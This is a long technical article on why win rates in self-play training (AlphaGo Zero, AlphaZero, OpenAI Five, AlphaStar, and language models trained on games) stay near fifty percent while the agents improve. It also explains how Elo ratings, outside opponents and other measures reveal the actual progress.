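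Stockfish's developers look for much smaller gains and have built their testing around this problem. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a sequential test, in which games continue until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses. The test also scores games in pairs, which saves a good deal of computing time. Even so, a Stockfish test posted on a computer-chess forum in *SPRT questions* was still undecided after 233,707 games. The modified program had won 38,339 games, lost 37,483 and drawn the rest, for a score of 50.18 percent, or about 1.3 Elo points. A lead of that size would be unusual between equal programs. But the test compared no gain with a specific larger gain, and the true value was probably between the two.

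Draws also keep scores close to fifty percent. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, equivalent to a score below 57 percent, yet it won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Adding up a hundred gains of 10 points assumes that strength lies on a single scale. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, write the assumption as

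logit(P_AB) + logit(P_BC) = logit(P_AC)

where P_AB is the probability that A beats B, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. This is the multiplication of odds from the start of the section. It fails in a cyclic game.

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can fail even when the players have a clear order. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. A is the best player, but adding the rating gaps between A and B and between B and C predicts that A beats C 96 percent of the time, rather than 55. If all three play each other equally often, Elo ranks B above A because B's large advantage over C outweighs its small disadvantage against A.

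Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that players' estimated ratings depend on who plays whom if the players cannot be ranked so that each is more likely to beat everyone below it.

Ratings based only on games between a run's own versions can also overstate progress. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play Go on a small board. A new network replaced the best one if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games against it, and the run's ratings came only from these matches. The last network was rated 4,720, but it won only 48 percent of its games against a network from another project rated about 3,000 on a different scale. Because the two scales have different starting points, gains are fairer to compare than ratings. From the 4th network to the 56th, the run's own ratings rose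 by 3,634 points, but the gain was only about 1,950 points under a rough calibration against the outside networks.

Pasqualini and colleagues say that rating networks only by their promotion matches clearly biases the ratings upwards. Luck explains part of this. A candidate exactly as strong as the current best has about a 2.6 percent chance of winning at least 55 percent of 400 independent games. The researchers had decided to stop the run after 40 failed candidates in a row. If the program had stopped improving, there would still have been about a two in three chance that at least one of 40 equally strong candidates passed, and that candidate would have been rated at least 35 points higher without being any stronger. Near the end of the run, promoted networks gained about 37 points each on the run's own scale, barely more than the minimum for passing. A new network may also have learned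 to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses, which would help it less against other opponents.

The same inflation occurred in Leela Zero, a public project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers played its networks against ELF, a fixed outside program, and rated ELF from the results. In a forum thread, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a user pointed out that two of ELF's ratings were 882 points apart, which would mean ELF could beat an identical copy of itself 99.4 percent of the time. Another user explained that the Leela Zero networks used as reference points had inflated ratings. Leela Zero did improve, though by less than its ratings suggested. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) reports that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks confirmed the improvement.

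A run's own ratings can also fail to show progress. LCZero's *Lc0 training* (2018), a guide for volunteers on a similar chess project, describes a stretch of about 300 networks in which the self-play rating fell substantially while ratings from games against other chess programs rose or stayed level. The guide tells volunteers not to get excited when the self-play rating rises or upset when it falls.

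## Training records of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The papers on the best-known self-play systems of 2017 to 2019 chart ratings and match results but do not plot the win rate in training games. The training win rates in this section are inferred from each project's rules for choosing opponents. These rules fix the win rate exactly for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, keep it within a narrow range for OpenAI Five, and allow more variation for AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II.

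### AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with three processes that ran at the same time. One updated the network and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. Another tested each copy in 400 games against the best network so far, and made the copy the new best if it won more than 55 percent. The third generated training data by having the best network play itself in batches of 25,000 games.

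In AlphaGo Zero's training, the same network played both sides of every game, and every game had a winner, so the training win rate was always 50 percent. The newest copy's win rate against the best network in test matches could not keep rising either. Once a copy passed 55 percent, it became the new best network, and later copies started out roughly even with it.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, or about 196 batches. DeepMind measured progress with an Elo rating based on games between different versions and programs, played at 0.4 seconds per move. The rating rose smoothly and after 36 hours passed that of AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match with the same time limits as the one against Lee Sedol.

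The style of the training games also changed. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. At ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours it most often played a corner sequence that professionals also use, and it later switched to a previously unknown variation. The change in policy was visible in the games even though the win rate stayed flat.

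A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that each iteration improved the system slightly and raised the quality of the next games. By the end, these gains had brought its rating to 5,185. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, was rated 4,858.

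AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which implies an expected win rate of 87 percent. It won 89 of 100 games in a separate match between them. The comparison is not exact, because the match allowed two hours per player and the rating games only five seconds per move. Still, the result suggests that the ratings at the top of the scale were not badly inflated, unlike Leela Zero's.

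DeepMind also tested how well the network predicted the moves of human professionals. This test was independent of the training run, but it was a poor measure of strength. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional moves more accurately, yet the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind dropped the replacement rule for AlphaZero. The program continually updated a single network, and the latest version played both sides. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each for 700,000 steps. With a draw counted as half a win, the average score in training was 50 percent at every step.

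DeepMind used Elo ratings from games at one second per move to track when AlphaZero overtook a strong existing program in each of chess, shogi and Go. After training, AlphaZero played 100-game matches at one minute per move. The Elo lead in the table is calculated from the match score.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Step | Opponent in final match | Wins, draws, losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
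| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 | about 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | about 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60, 0, 40 | about 70 |

In chess, the first 300,000 training steps took AlphaZero from random moves to the level of a champion program. The remaining 400,000 steps added perhaps 100 rating points, and possibly fewer. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so part of its lead at one minute per move may come from the slower games and not from further training. Draws also compress the chess ratings.

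AlphaZero improved more after the overtaking point in the other two games. In shogi it gained up to about 400 points. In Go it matched AlphaGo Lee at step 165,000 and finished ahead of the version of AlphaGo Zero that had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which implies a gain of several hundred points.

The average score in training was the same in all three games and throughout each run. An observer could not have learned from it that the chess program was improving more slowly by the second half of its training, or that the Go program still had much room to improve.

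### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and it is hard to tell from the result alone which of thousands of actions were good. OpenAI therefore also rewarded the agent for things human players consider useful, such as gaining gold and destroying buildings, and penalised it when a hero died.

Without adjustment, this reward would probably have risen during training as both teams learned to collect more gold. Berner and colleagues made it zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If the heroes on one team earn 10 each and those on the other earn 8 each, they receive +2 and −2 after the subtraction. If both teams then become twice as good at collecting gold and earn 20 and 16, they receive +4 and −4. The average over all ten heroes is zero in both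 cases.

The latest version played 80 percent of its games against itself. In those games, its average reward was zero and its win rate 50 percent, whatever it had learned. It played the other 20 percent against older versions, and winning all of them would have raised its overall win rate to only 60 percent.

OpenAI Five was also rewarded for things other than winning, such as gold and buildings. While investigating an unrelated fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero let the agent beat the unaltered version in about 55 percent of games. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the other rewards. The agent could therefore have become stronger in a direction where the gradient was close to zero.

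### What the choice of old opponents showed

OpenAI Five's method of choosing older opponents gave a measure of progress from inside the training run. Each saved version i had a quality score q_i, and the system chose it with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ_j e^(q_j).

A version with a higher score was therefore a more frequent opponent. Every ten iterations, the system added the current agent to the pool and gave it the highest score then in the pool. If the current agent lost to an old version, that version's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

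q_i ← q_i − η / (N · p_i)

N is the number of versions in the pool, and η is a constant, which OpenAI set to 0.01. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that some versions play less often than others. If the current agent beats version i with probability w_i, the average fall in that version's score per game against the pool is

p_i · w_i · η / (N · p_i) = η · w_i / N.

The p_i cancels, so on average a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. With 100 versions in the pool and 100,000 games, the score would fall by 9.5 for a version that loses 95 percent of the time and by 5.5 for one that loses 55 percent of the time. If they started level, their scores would then differ by 4, and the system would choose the stronger version about 55 times as often, because e⁴ is about 55.

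When the agent improves quickly, it soon beats old versions almost every time. Their scores drop, so the agent plays nearly all its games against recent versions. If it stopped improving, it would beat each newly saved version half the time. The scores of these versions would all fall at the same pace, and the system would choose them equally often. The spread of the scores therefore shows the pace of improvement, even though the win rate in most games is fixed.

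Berner and colleagues plotted each past version's chance of being selected as an opponent at several points early in training. At first, only recent versions had much chance of selection. Later, the opponents included many more old versions. Berner and colleagues concluded from this change that progress had slowed after a warm-up period.

The scores show how fast an agent is outpacing its own earlier versions, which is not necessarily how fast it is improving against other opponents. They also never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version becomes a more frequent opponent only gradually, as the scores of the others fall.

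The rule also lowers the agent's overall win rate against the pool, compared with drawing opponents at random, because the system stops choosing an old version as soon as it becomes easy to beat.

### TrueSkill and matches against professionals

OpenAI's main automatic measure of OpenAI Five's strength was its TrueSkill rating against 83 frozen reference agents. A separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the latest version, ran 750 games between it and reference agents of similar strength, and recorded a score. Each round took about two hours. Random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of games.

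The curve probably rates the early agents too low. During the ten months of training, the publisher of Dota 2 released new versions of the game, and OpenAI gave the agent new actions and information. All the rating games used the final version of the game, for which the early agents had not trained. Berner and colleagues think this partly explains a bend in the curve about three quarters of the way through the run, when they had just upgraded the game and given the agent control of a new action.

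Matches against strong human teams are a check on the rating. The table lists the main matches. It leaves out an August match against a team of commentators, which OpenAI Five won 2–1.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
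| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The opponents differed in strength, and the rules for choosing heroes varied from match to match. All the games used a simplified form of Dota 2, with at most 17 of its 117 heroes. But a change from losing most games to winning all of them is hard to explain without a large improvement. The training rules kept the win rate in training between about 50 and 60 percent throughout.

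### Rerun

After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. OpenAI wanted to measure how much time and computing power it had saved during the first run by adapting the existing agent after each change to the game or the network, instead of training a new one. Rerun used the final version of the game and the network from the start, and kept the same rules for rewards and opponents. Its training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power of the first run.

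Berner and colleagues give Rerun's TrueSkill score on four dates, each of which marks the start of a change to a training setting.

| Day | TrueSkill | Average gain per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 232 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 245 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

The gain in the first row is measured from random play on day 0. Progress was much slower after the first two weeks, but the 13 points gained between days 33 and 42 still mean that the later version would beat the earlier one about 90 percent of the time. Rerun played 80 percent of its games against its current self and won half of those throughout training.

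Rerun eventually won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI then stopped training because it had met its goal of confirming that its final code and settings could reproduce OpenAI Five's performance. Berner and colleagues believe Rerun would have kept improving, because its rating was still rising and they had not yet moved all the training settings to their final values.

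Berner and colleagues say that the original run "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level" than Rerun reached. Both agents played most of their games against themselves, so the win rate in those games would have been equally flat for the stalled run and the one still improving.

One problem did show up in the training reward. In an earlier attempt at Rerun, the agents began to use Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. Both the TrueSkill score and the reward per game fell. The fall in reward presumably came from the games against older versions, because the reward averages zero in the other games. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, TrueSkill kept rising.

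### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. Many of these strategies form cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes forgetting how to beat earlier opponents as the most obvious drawback of self-play.

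*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., *Nature*, 2019) describes AlphaStar's league of agents, which was intended to prevent this. The agents first learned to imitate human players. DeepMind then trained twelve of them against one another for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

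Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, which had to learn to beat every other agent. Another three, called main exploiters, trained mostly against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. The remaining six, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

A main agent played 35 percent of its games against the current main agents and 50 percent against past players from the whole league. The other 15 percent were against earlier main agents that it could no longer beat and against past exploiters. If there were no such players, it used these games for more self-play.

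The league chose past players according to x, the agent's probability of beating each one. The standard rule gave each player a weight of (1 − x)^k, where k sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents, so the league never chose a player that the agent always beat. A struggling agent could learn little from far stronger opponents, so the league then used the weight x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is one half. This weight is a quarter of the reward variance from the section on gradients, so the rule favoured opponents against whom the results varied most.

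The next table applies these rules to an invented league of three players, with k set to 2. It shows the share of games against each player and the agent's resulting win rate.

| Agent's chance of beating the player | All players equally likely | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| **Overall win rate** | **53%** | **29%** | **48%** |

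At the same skill level, an agent wins 53, 29 or 48 percent of its games depending on how the league picks its opponents, so AlphaStar's training win rate was not fixed at 50 percent. In games between current main agents, the average over all three races had to be 50 percent, but one race could be ahead of another. In games against past players, a main agent mostly met opponents it still had trouble beating, and once it learned to beat one, the league chose others. The agent's win rate could therefore stay low while it improved.

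By contrast, a main exploiter's win rate would have risen and dropped back repeatedly. Each main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games or ran out of time. The league then saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human play, so a drop would have meant only that the exploiter had started again.

Vinyals and colleagues measured progress within the league by playing all its members against one another and calculating Elo ratings, with one of the game's built-in computer players fixed at zero. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races. The exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents had become harder to exploit.

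The AlphaStar team also checked for cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. Among the main agents and their past copies, newer versions consistently beat older ones, and there were only about 200 such cycles. Including the exploiters raised the count to about three million. An Elo rating therefore summarized the main agents' strength reasonably well but the exploiters' strength poorly.

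In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared the league's way of choosing opponents with simple self-play. Simple self-play also produced agents with high Elo ratings, but they were more likely to lose to some earlier version of themselves. An average rating can hide the fact that an agent has forgotten how to beat an earlier version, and the researchers also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any past version.

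To measure AlphaStar against outside opponents, DeepMind entered it on Battle.net, the game's official online service, at three stages of training. The version that had only imitated humans had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of ranked players. After 27 days in the league, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5 percent. After 44 days, its ratings for the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. It was then above 99.8 percent of players and in Grandmaster, the top division.

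The improvement between the first and last tests is far too large to be chance, but the improvement between days 27 and 44 is less certain. DeepMind stopped the day-27 test early because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised. Its rating was still rising, so the result was probably too low. The last test had only 30 games per race, which gives a standard error of about 130 points against evenly matched opponents under the formula DeepMind used to estimate the ratings.

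### QZero and later runs

A recent Go program, QZero, trained on much less hardware than DeepMind's systems. *Mastering Chess and Shogi* reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. QZero used one graphics card to generate games and six more to train its network. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* explains that QZero does no search. Its network estimates how well each possible move will turn out, and the program tends to choose moves with high estimates.

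QZero played both sides of its training games for five months, with an updated network every five minutes. Its reward depended on the margin of victory. A 9.5-point win gave the winner about +7 and the loser about −7. As with OpenAI Five, the average reward over both sides was therefore zero, and the win rate was 50 percent by design.

The first three attempts to train QZero failed. The network's estimates collapsed to the same value for every move and did not recover. The loss, which measured how closely these estimates matched the network's own later estimates, stayed low throughout. The researchers then began training with actual game results instead of the network's estimates, and this worked in all three attempts. QZero also played against itself in the failed runs, so its win rate and average reward would have been the same as in the successful runs.

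The researchers tracked the successful run by adding up the latest network's win rates against earlier ones, the sum discussed in the previous section. They had planned to make QZero's choice of moves less random as it approached its best play. But the sum kept rising in a nearly straight line, so they decided that training was far from finished and left the randomness unchanged.

At the end of the five months, QZero played people on an online Go service and settled at 5-dan. The researchers estimate its Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100, compared with about 2,200 for the original AlphaGo without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero without search. The test confirms that QZero learned to play well, but it doesn't show when QZero improved because it took place only at the end. QZero always chose the move with the highest estimate in these games, whereas it chose partly at random in training, so its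 training games made it look much weaker than it was.

Researchers still use mixed pools of opponents like AlphaStar's. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong opponents, deliberately flawed players and the agent's own past versions. Because these opponents differ greatly in strength, the agent's overall win rate would depend heavily on how often it met each kind.

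### How independent the outside measures were

Most of the reference agents used to calculate OpenAI Five's TrueSkill score came from its own training run. The score can therefore show that an agent is better than its predecessors, but it cannot reveal a weakness the agent shares with all of them.

OpenAI had met this problem with an earlier program for one-on-one Dota 2. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that on 11 August 2017 the bot won 60 percent of its games against the previous day's version. That earlier version had just beaten Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0, and he had called it unbeatable. But visitors at a tournament played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of trick that defeated it. One was to lure a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell. The bot had trouble because these situations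 were very different from those in its training.

OpenAI Five had a harder test of this kind in April 2019, when OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, so it still had weaknesses, but they were much harder to find than the earlier bot's.

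DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero against separate programs that did not take part in its training. These programs were still closely related to it, since AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human is also indirect, because it comes from wins against programs that had beaten champions. Stockfish and Elmo were more independent opponents for AlphaZero, because other developers had written them and they used a different kind of search and hand-written rules for judging positions.

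DeepMind did not choose AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net, and the opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not prepare for it or look for weaknesses over many games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test therefore measures ordinary playing strength and does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. As a partial check, they also tested the main agents against 17 agents from outside the league that were trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against these agents as training went on.

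The most independent tests were the least frequent. AlphaStar played on Battle.net at three points in its training, and QZero has one reported test against people. OpenAI Five played the professional and veteran teams in the table on six occasions in about eight months, while OpenAI updated its TrueSkill score every two hours. The six matches were enough to confirm that OpenAI Five had become much stronger, but only the more frequent ratings could show roughly when its improvement levelled off.

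## Experiments that logged the win rate and an outside score in the same run

The runs in the previous section were too expensive to repeat many times. In smaller experiments, researchers can train several agents that differ in one respect, such as the opponent, and give them all the same tests. With language models, the outside test can be something other than a game. For example, researchers can train a model on poker and then check whether it has become better at mathematics.

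### Self-play and a fixed opponent in poker

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a three-card deck and bet on who has the higher one. To compare opponents, the researchers trained copies on Kuhn poker alone for 400 steps with the same settings. One copy played against itself, and another played against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a Google model that stayed the same throughout.

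| Training step | Self-play model's win rate against itself 16 steps earlier | Other model's win rate against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

The self-play model did better on reasoning tests than the model trained against Gemini, even though, judging by these win rates, it had learned almost nothing and the other model a great deal. It scored about 40 percent in mathematics and 45 percent in general reasoning, 5 and 3 percentage points more than the other model. Neither model saw a mathematics problem during this training. The self-play model's mathematics average rose from 31.2 before training to 39.6 at the end, while its win rate against its recent self moved by less than two points.

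The self-play model's written reasoning also changed. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify it at three points in training. Use of expected-value calculations rose from 15 to 78 percent in games and from 12 to 28 percent in math solutions.

Win rates of 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 percent correspond to Elo leads of about 16, 12 and 6 points over the version 16 steps earlier. If the lead averaged about 11 points, the 24 such intervals up to step 384 would add up to about 270 points, enough to beat the first version 83 percent of the time. But the win rates are also compatible with no gain. If each came from 512 games, the number Liu and colleagues played in tests against another Gemini model, its standard error would be 2.2 percentage points. They take the steady 50 to 52 percent as confirmation that the opponent kept pace with the model. The win rates alone can't show that the model improved, so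 the evidence has to come from the reasoning tests.

### Whether the rising curve shows exploitation

Liu and colleagues think the model trained against Gemini won more and more games because it learned to exploit Gemini's fixed strategy. The trained model's lower reasoning scores fit this explanation, as does their observation that training against fixed models levelled off once the model had found winning strategies. However, these results could have other causes.

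The model trained against Gemini may simply have started learning late. At step 16 it was losing every game, so every game had the same reward and the model had little to learn from. Liu and colleagues say it did no effective learning before step 128. The self-play model had close games from the beginning and may have scored higher because more of its training was useful.

Some of the rise against Gemini probably came from learning to write valid moves. A third copy of the model trained against an opponent that played random valid moves, and its training collapsed. Liu and colleagues explain that this copy could win only by writing valid moves for a whole game, which it rarely did. Gemini sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the copy trained against it some wins to learn from. A model that learns to write valid moves will win more games against any opponent, so this part of the rise is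 not exploitation.

The rise may also be less certain than it looks. In a separate test, the untrained model won 21.5 percent of its Kuhn poker games against the same Gemini model, so a win rate of zero after 16 steps of training is odd. The three win rates against Gemini during training are all multiples of one eighth, which may mean that each comes from a small number of games.

A direct test of exploitation would be to have both trained models play Kuhn poker against each other and against opponents that neither had played. If the Gemini-trained model beat Gemini but did badly against the others, exploitation would be the likely explanation. The reasoning scores can't show whether the model exploited Gemini, because a model could become good at poker in general without improving at mathematics.

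Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for a model trained by self-play on all three games, from 34.0 to 44.5 on average over the reasoning benchmarks. This gain is relative to the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much self-play adds over training against a fixed opponent. The evidence on that is the 5-point and 3-point differences in the poker experiment. The untrained model was also shown a few worked examples with its questions, while the trained models were not. The examples probably helped the untrained model and so reduced the measured gain.

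### Self-play runs that differ in the learning method

Two self-play runs can have the same average reward and very different results. Liu and colleagues normally subtract a separate running average of the reward for each role (see the section on gradients). When they didn't, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent at around step 150. The size of the gradient fluctuated and then dropped to almost zero after step 200, whereas it stayed near 0.1 throughout the run with the running averages. The average reward over the two sides was zero in both runs.

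The size of the gradient was a better guide here than the reward, although a non-zero gradient isn't proof of learning.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much larger collection of text games, with 336 variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. They then trained it further with self-play, comparing two methods of estimating the expected reward. Liu and colleagues' method kept a separate running average for each variant and role. The other method combined the results in the current batch with an estimate based on the whole collection. Most variants came up only a few times, so the separate averages were unreliable.

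Both runs used the same games, starting model and self-play rule. With separate averages, the benchmark score fell below its starting point by step 40 and recovered only at the end of the 200 steps. With the combined estimate, the score was above its starting point at every checkpoint and reached 64.9.

Li and colleagues also tested the models against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 54 game variants not used in training. The model trained on the large collection won 39.7 percent of its best-of-three series before self-play and 42.5 percent after self-play with the combined estimate. With 702 series in each test, a difference of 2.8 points could easily be chance. A model that went through the same two stages on Liu and colleagues' three games, with separate averages, improved from 26.7 to 33.5 percent, which is probably a real gain. This model improved more on the variants but less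 on the benchmarks, where its average rose by 1.9 points, against 2.4 for the model trained on the large collection.

The one informative number in the training logs was the share of drawn games. On the three original games, it rose from 7 to 25 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, and to between 25 and 31 percent for all four models that Li and colleagues tried. Part of this rise probably reflects better play in tic-tac-toe, but more draws also lower the variance of the reward, which fell from about 0.93 to 0.75 for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the larger collection, draws stayed between 3 and 15 percent.

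### Different opponents in a card game and in badminton

In Big 2, four players race to get rid of their cards. One of them wins each game, so when the same agent plays all four seats, its win rate is 25 percent. Its average score is zero, because each loser loses a point for every card they have left and the winner gains those points.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained each agent for 320,000 games and then tested it against three hand-written programs. Random picks any legal play, Greedy plays its weakest legal cards, and Smart follows more careful rules. In each test the agent played 1,000 games against three copies of one program, so an agent only as strong as that program would win about 25 percent. The table gives the results for PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

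| Opponents in training | Win rate against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version of the agent | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart was the worst of the three at beating Smart, behind even an agent that had never played Smart. Patwa suggests that the games covered only a narrow range of situations because Smart always plays the same way in the same position. With enough training and exploration, an agent could in principle learn the best possible reply to Smart. At this scale, exploiting a fixed opponent was harder than one might expect from Liu and colleagues' explanation of their poker result.

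The Big 2 comparison is also confounded by the amount of training data. In self-play, the agent learned from its decisions in all four seats. Against Smart, it played only one seat, so it had roughly a quarter as many decisions to learn from per game. This difference alone could explain why training against Smart produced a worse agent.

Patwa also ran each condition only once. The 5.7-point gap between the first and last agents against Smart has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is larger than chance in the test games would normally produce. The 2.9-point gap between current and saved opponents is within the range chance would normally produce. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs. Patwa repeated the comparison with a second method, which estimates the eventual score of each possible play. Training against the current version again came first on all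 three tests, but this time training against saved versions came last.

The learning method mattered at least as much as the choice of opponent. The agents that trained against their current selves all won exactly a quarter of their training games, but their final win rates against Smart ranged from 27.3 percent for the weakest method to 43.5 percent for the strongest. PPO reached only 37.1 percent without a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

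The badminton experiment *ShuttleArena* studied how long agents keep improving, and repeated its main comparison with five random seeds. The agents trained mainly against recent versions of themselves for the first 3 million steps. Each run then split into two branches, one that continued in the same way and one that switched to the broader pool of opponents described earlier. Ratings from matches between saved versions levelled off at about 3 million steps in the first branch, but kept rising until about 5 to 6 million steps in the second.

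After their ratings levelled off, the agents in the first branch began improving again when their opponents changed. They had probably already learned most of what they could from playing their recent opponents.

The second branch had advantages besides variety. Its share of hand-written opponents doubled from 5 to 10 percent. It also trained mostly against older versions, and the rating pool consisted of versions saved throughout training, so its agents may have done better partly because they had practised against players like those in the test. Results varied a good deal between seeds, but the average difference was clear.

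### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In the hide-and-seek experiment, the training reward could change because hiders and seekers have different jobs. At each moment, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither side receives a reward for touching objects. During the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers can't move and neither side scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

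Baker and colleagues identified six stages. The number of games is approximate and marks the start of each stage.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
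| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The reward rose and fell as the advantage shifted between the two sides. As an invented example, suppose the hiders stay out of sight 70 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.4. If the seekers then learn to use ramps and the hiders stay out of sight only 40 percent of the time, the hiders' average reward falls to −0.2, even though they are as good at hiding as before.

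The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence in stage 6 (see the first section). Baker and colleagues conclude that a new skill need not change a team's reward.

To follow the stages, the researchers measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and counted how many they locked. When the hiders began to build shelters, they moved and locked far more boxes during the preparation time. These measures reflect the behaviour more directly than the reward does, but someone has to know which objects matter, and the distance an object moved does not show where it went.

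The agents were also tested on five tasks outside the game, such as finding the way back to a starting point. On three of the five, they learned faster and did better than agents without hide-and-seek training, though not by much. These results are weaker evidence of general ability than the six stages might suggest. The stages themselves are well supported, since they come from three independent runs.

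### Models that set tasks for each other

Some language models train without an opponent or a fixed set of problems. One copy of the model, the setter, writes tasks, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. (Attacker and defender models, which a later section covers, are a related arrangement.) In some of these systems, including R-Zero, the setter earns most for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. If p is the solver's success rate on a task, one suitable reward for the setter is

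r = 1 − |2p − 1|.

The setter's reward is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.8 when p is 0.4 or 0.6, and 0 when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

This reward pushes the solver's success rate back towards 50 percent. The one-number example from the section on gradients shows how, if the task's difficulty replaces the opponent's skill. When skill and difficulty are equal, the solver succeeds half the time. If training raises its skill by 0.4 units, its success rate rises to about 60 percent and the setter's reward drops to 0.8. The setter can recover the lost reward by making its tasks 0.4 units harder, which returns the success rate to 50 percent. After ten such rounds, the solver would get 98 percent of the original tasks right, but its training score would have stayed between 50 and 60 percent. Tasks that the solver gets right about half the time also give it varied rewards, which helps keep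 its gradient from vanishing.

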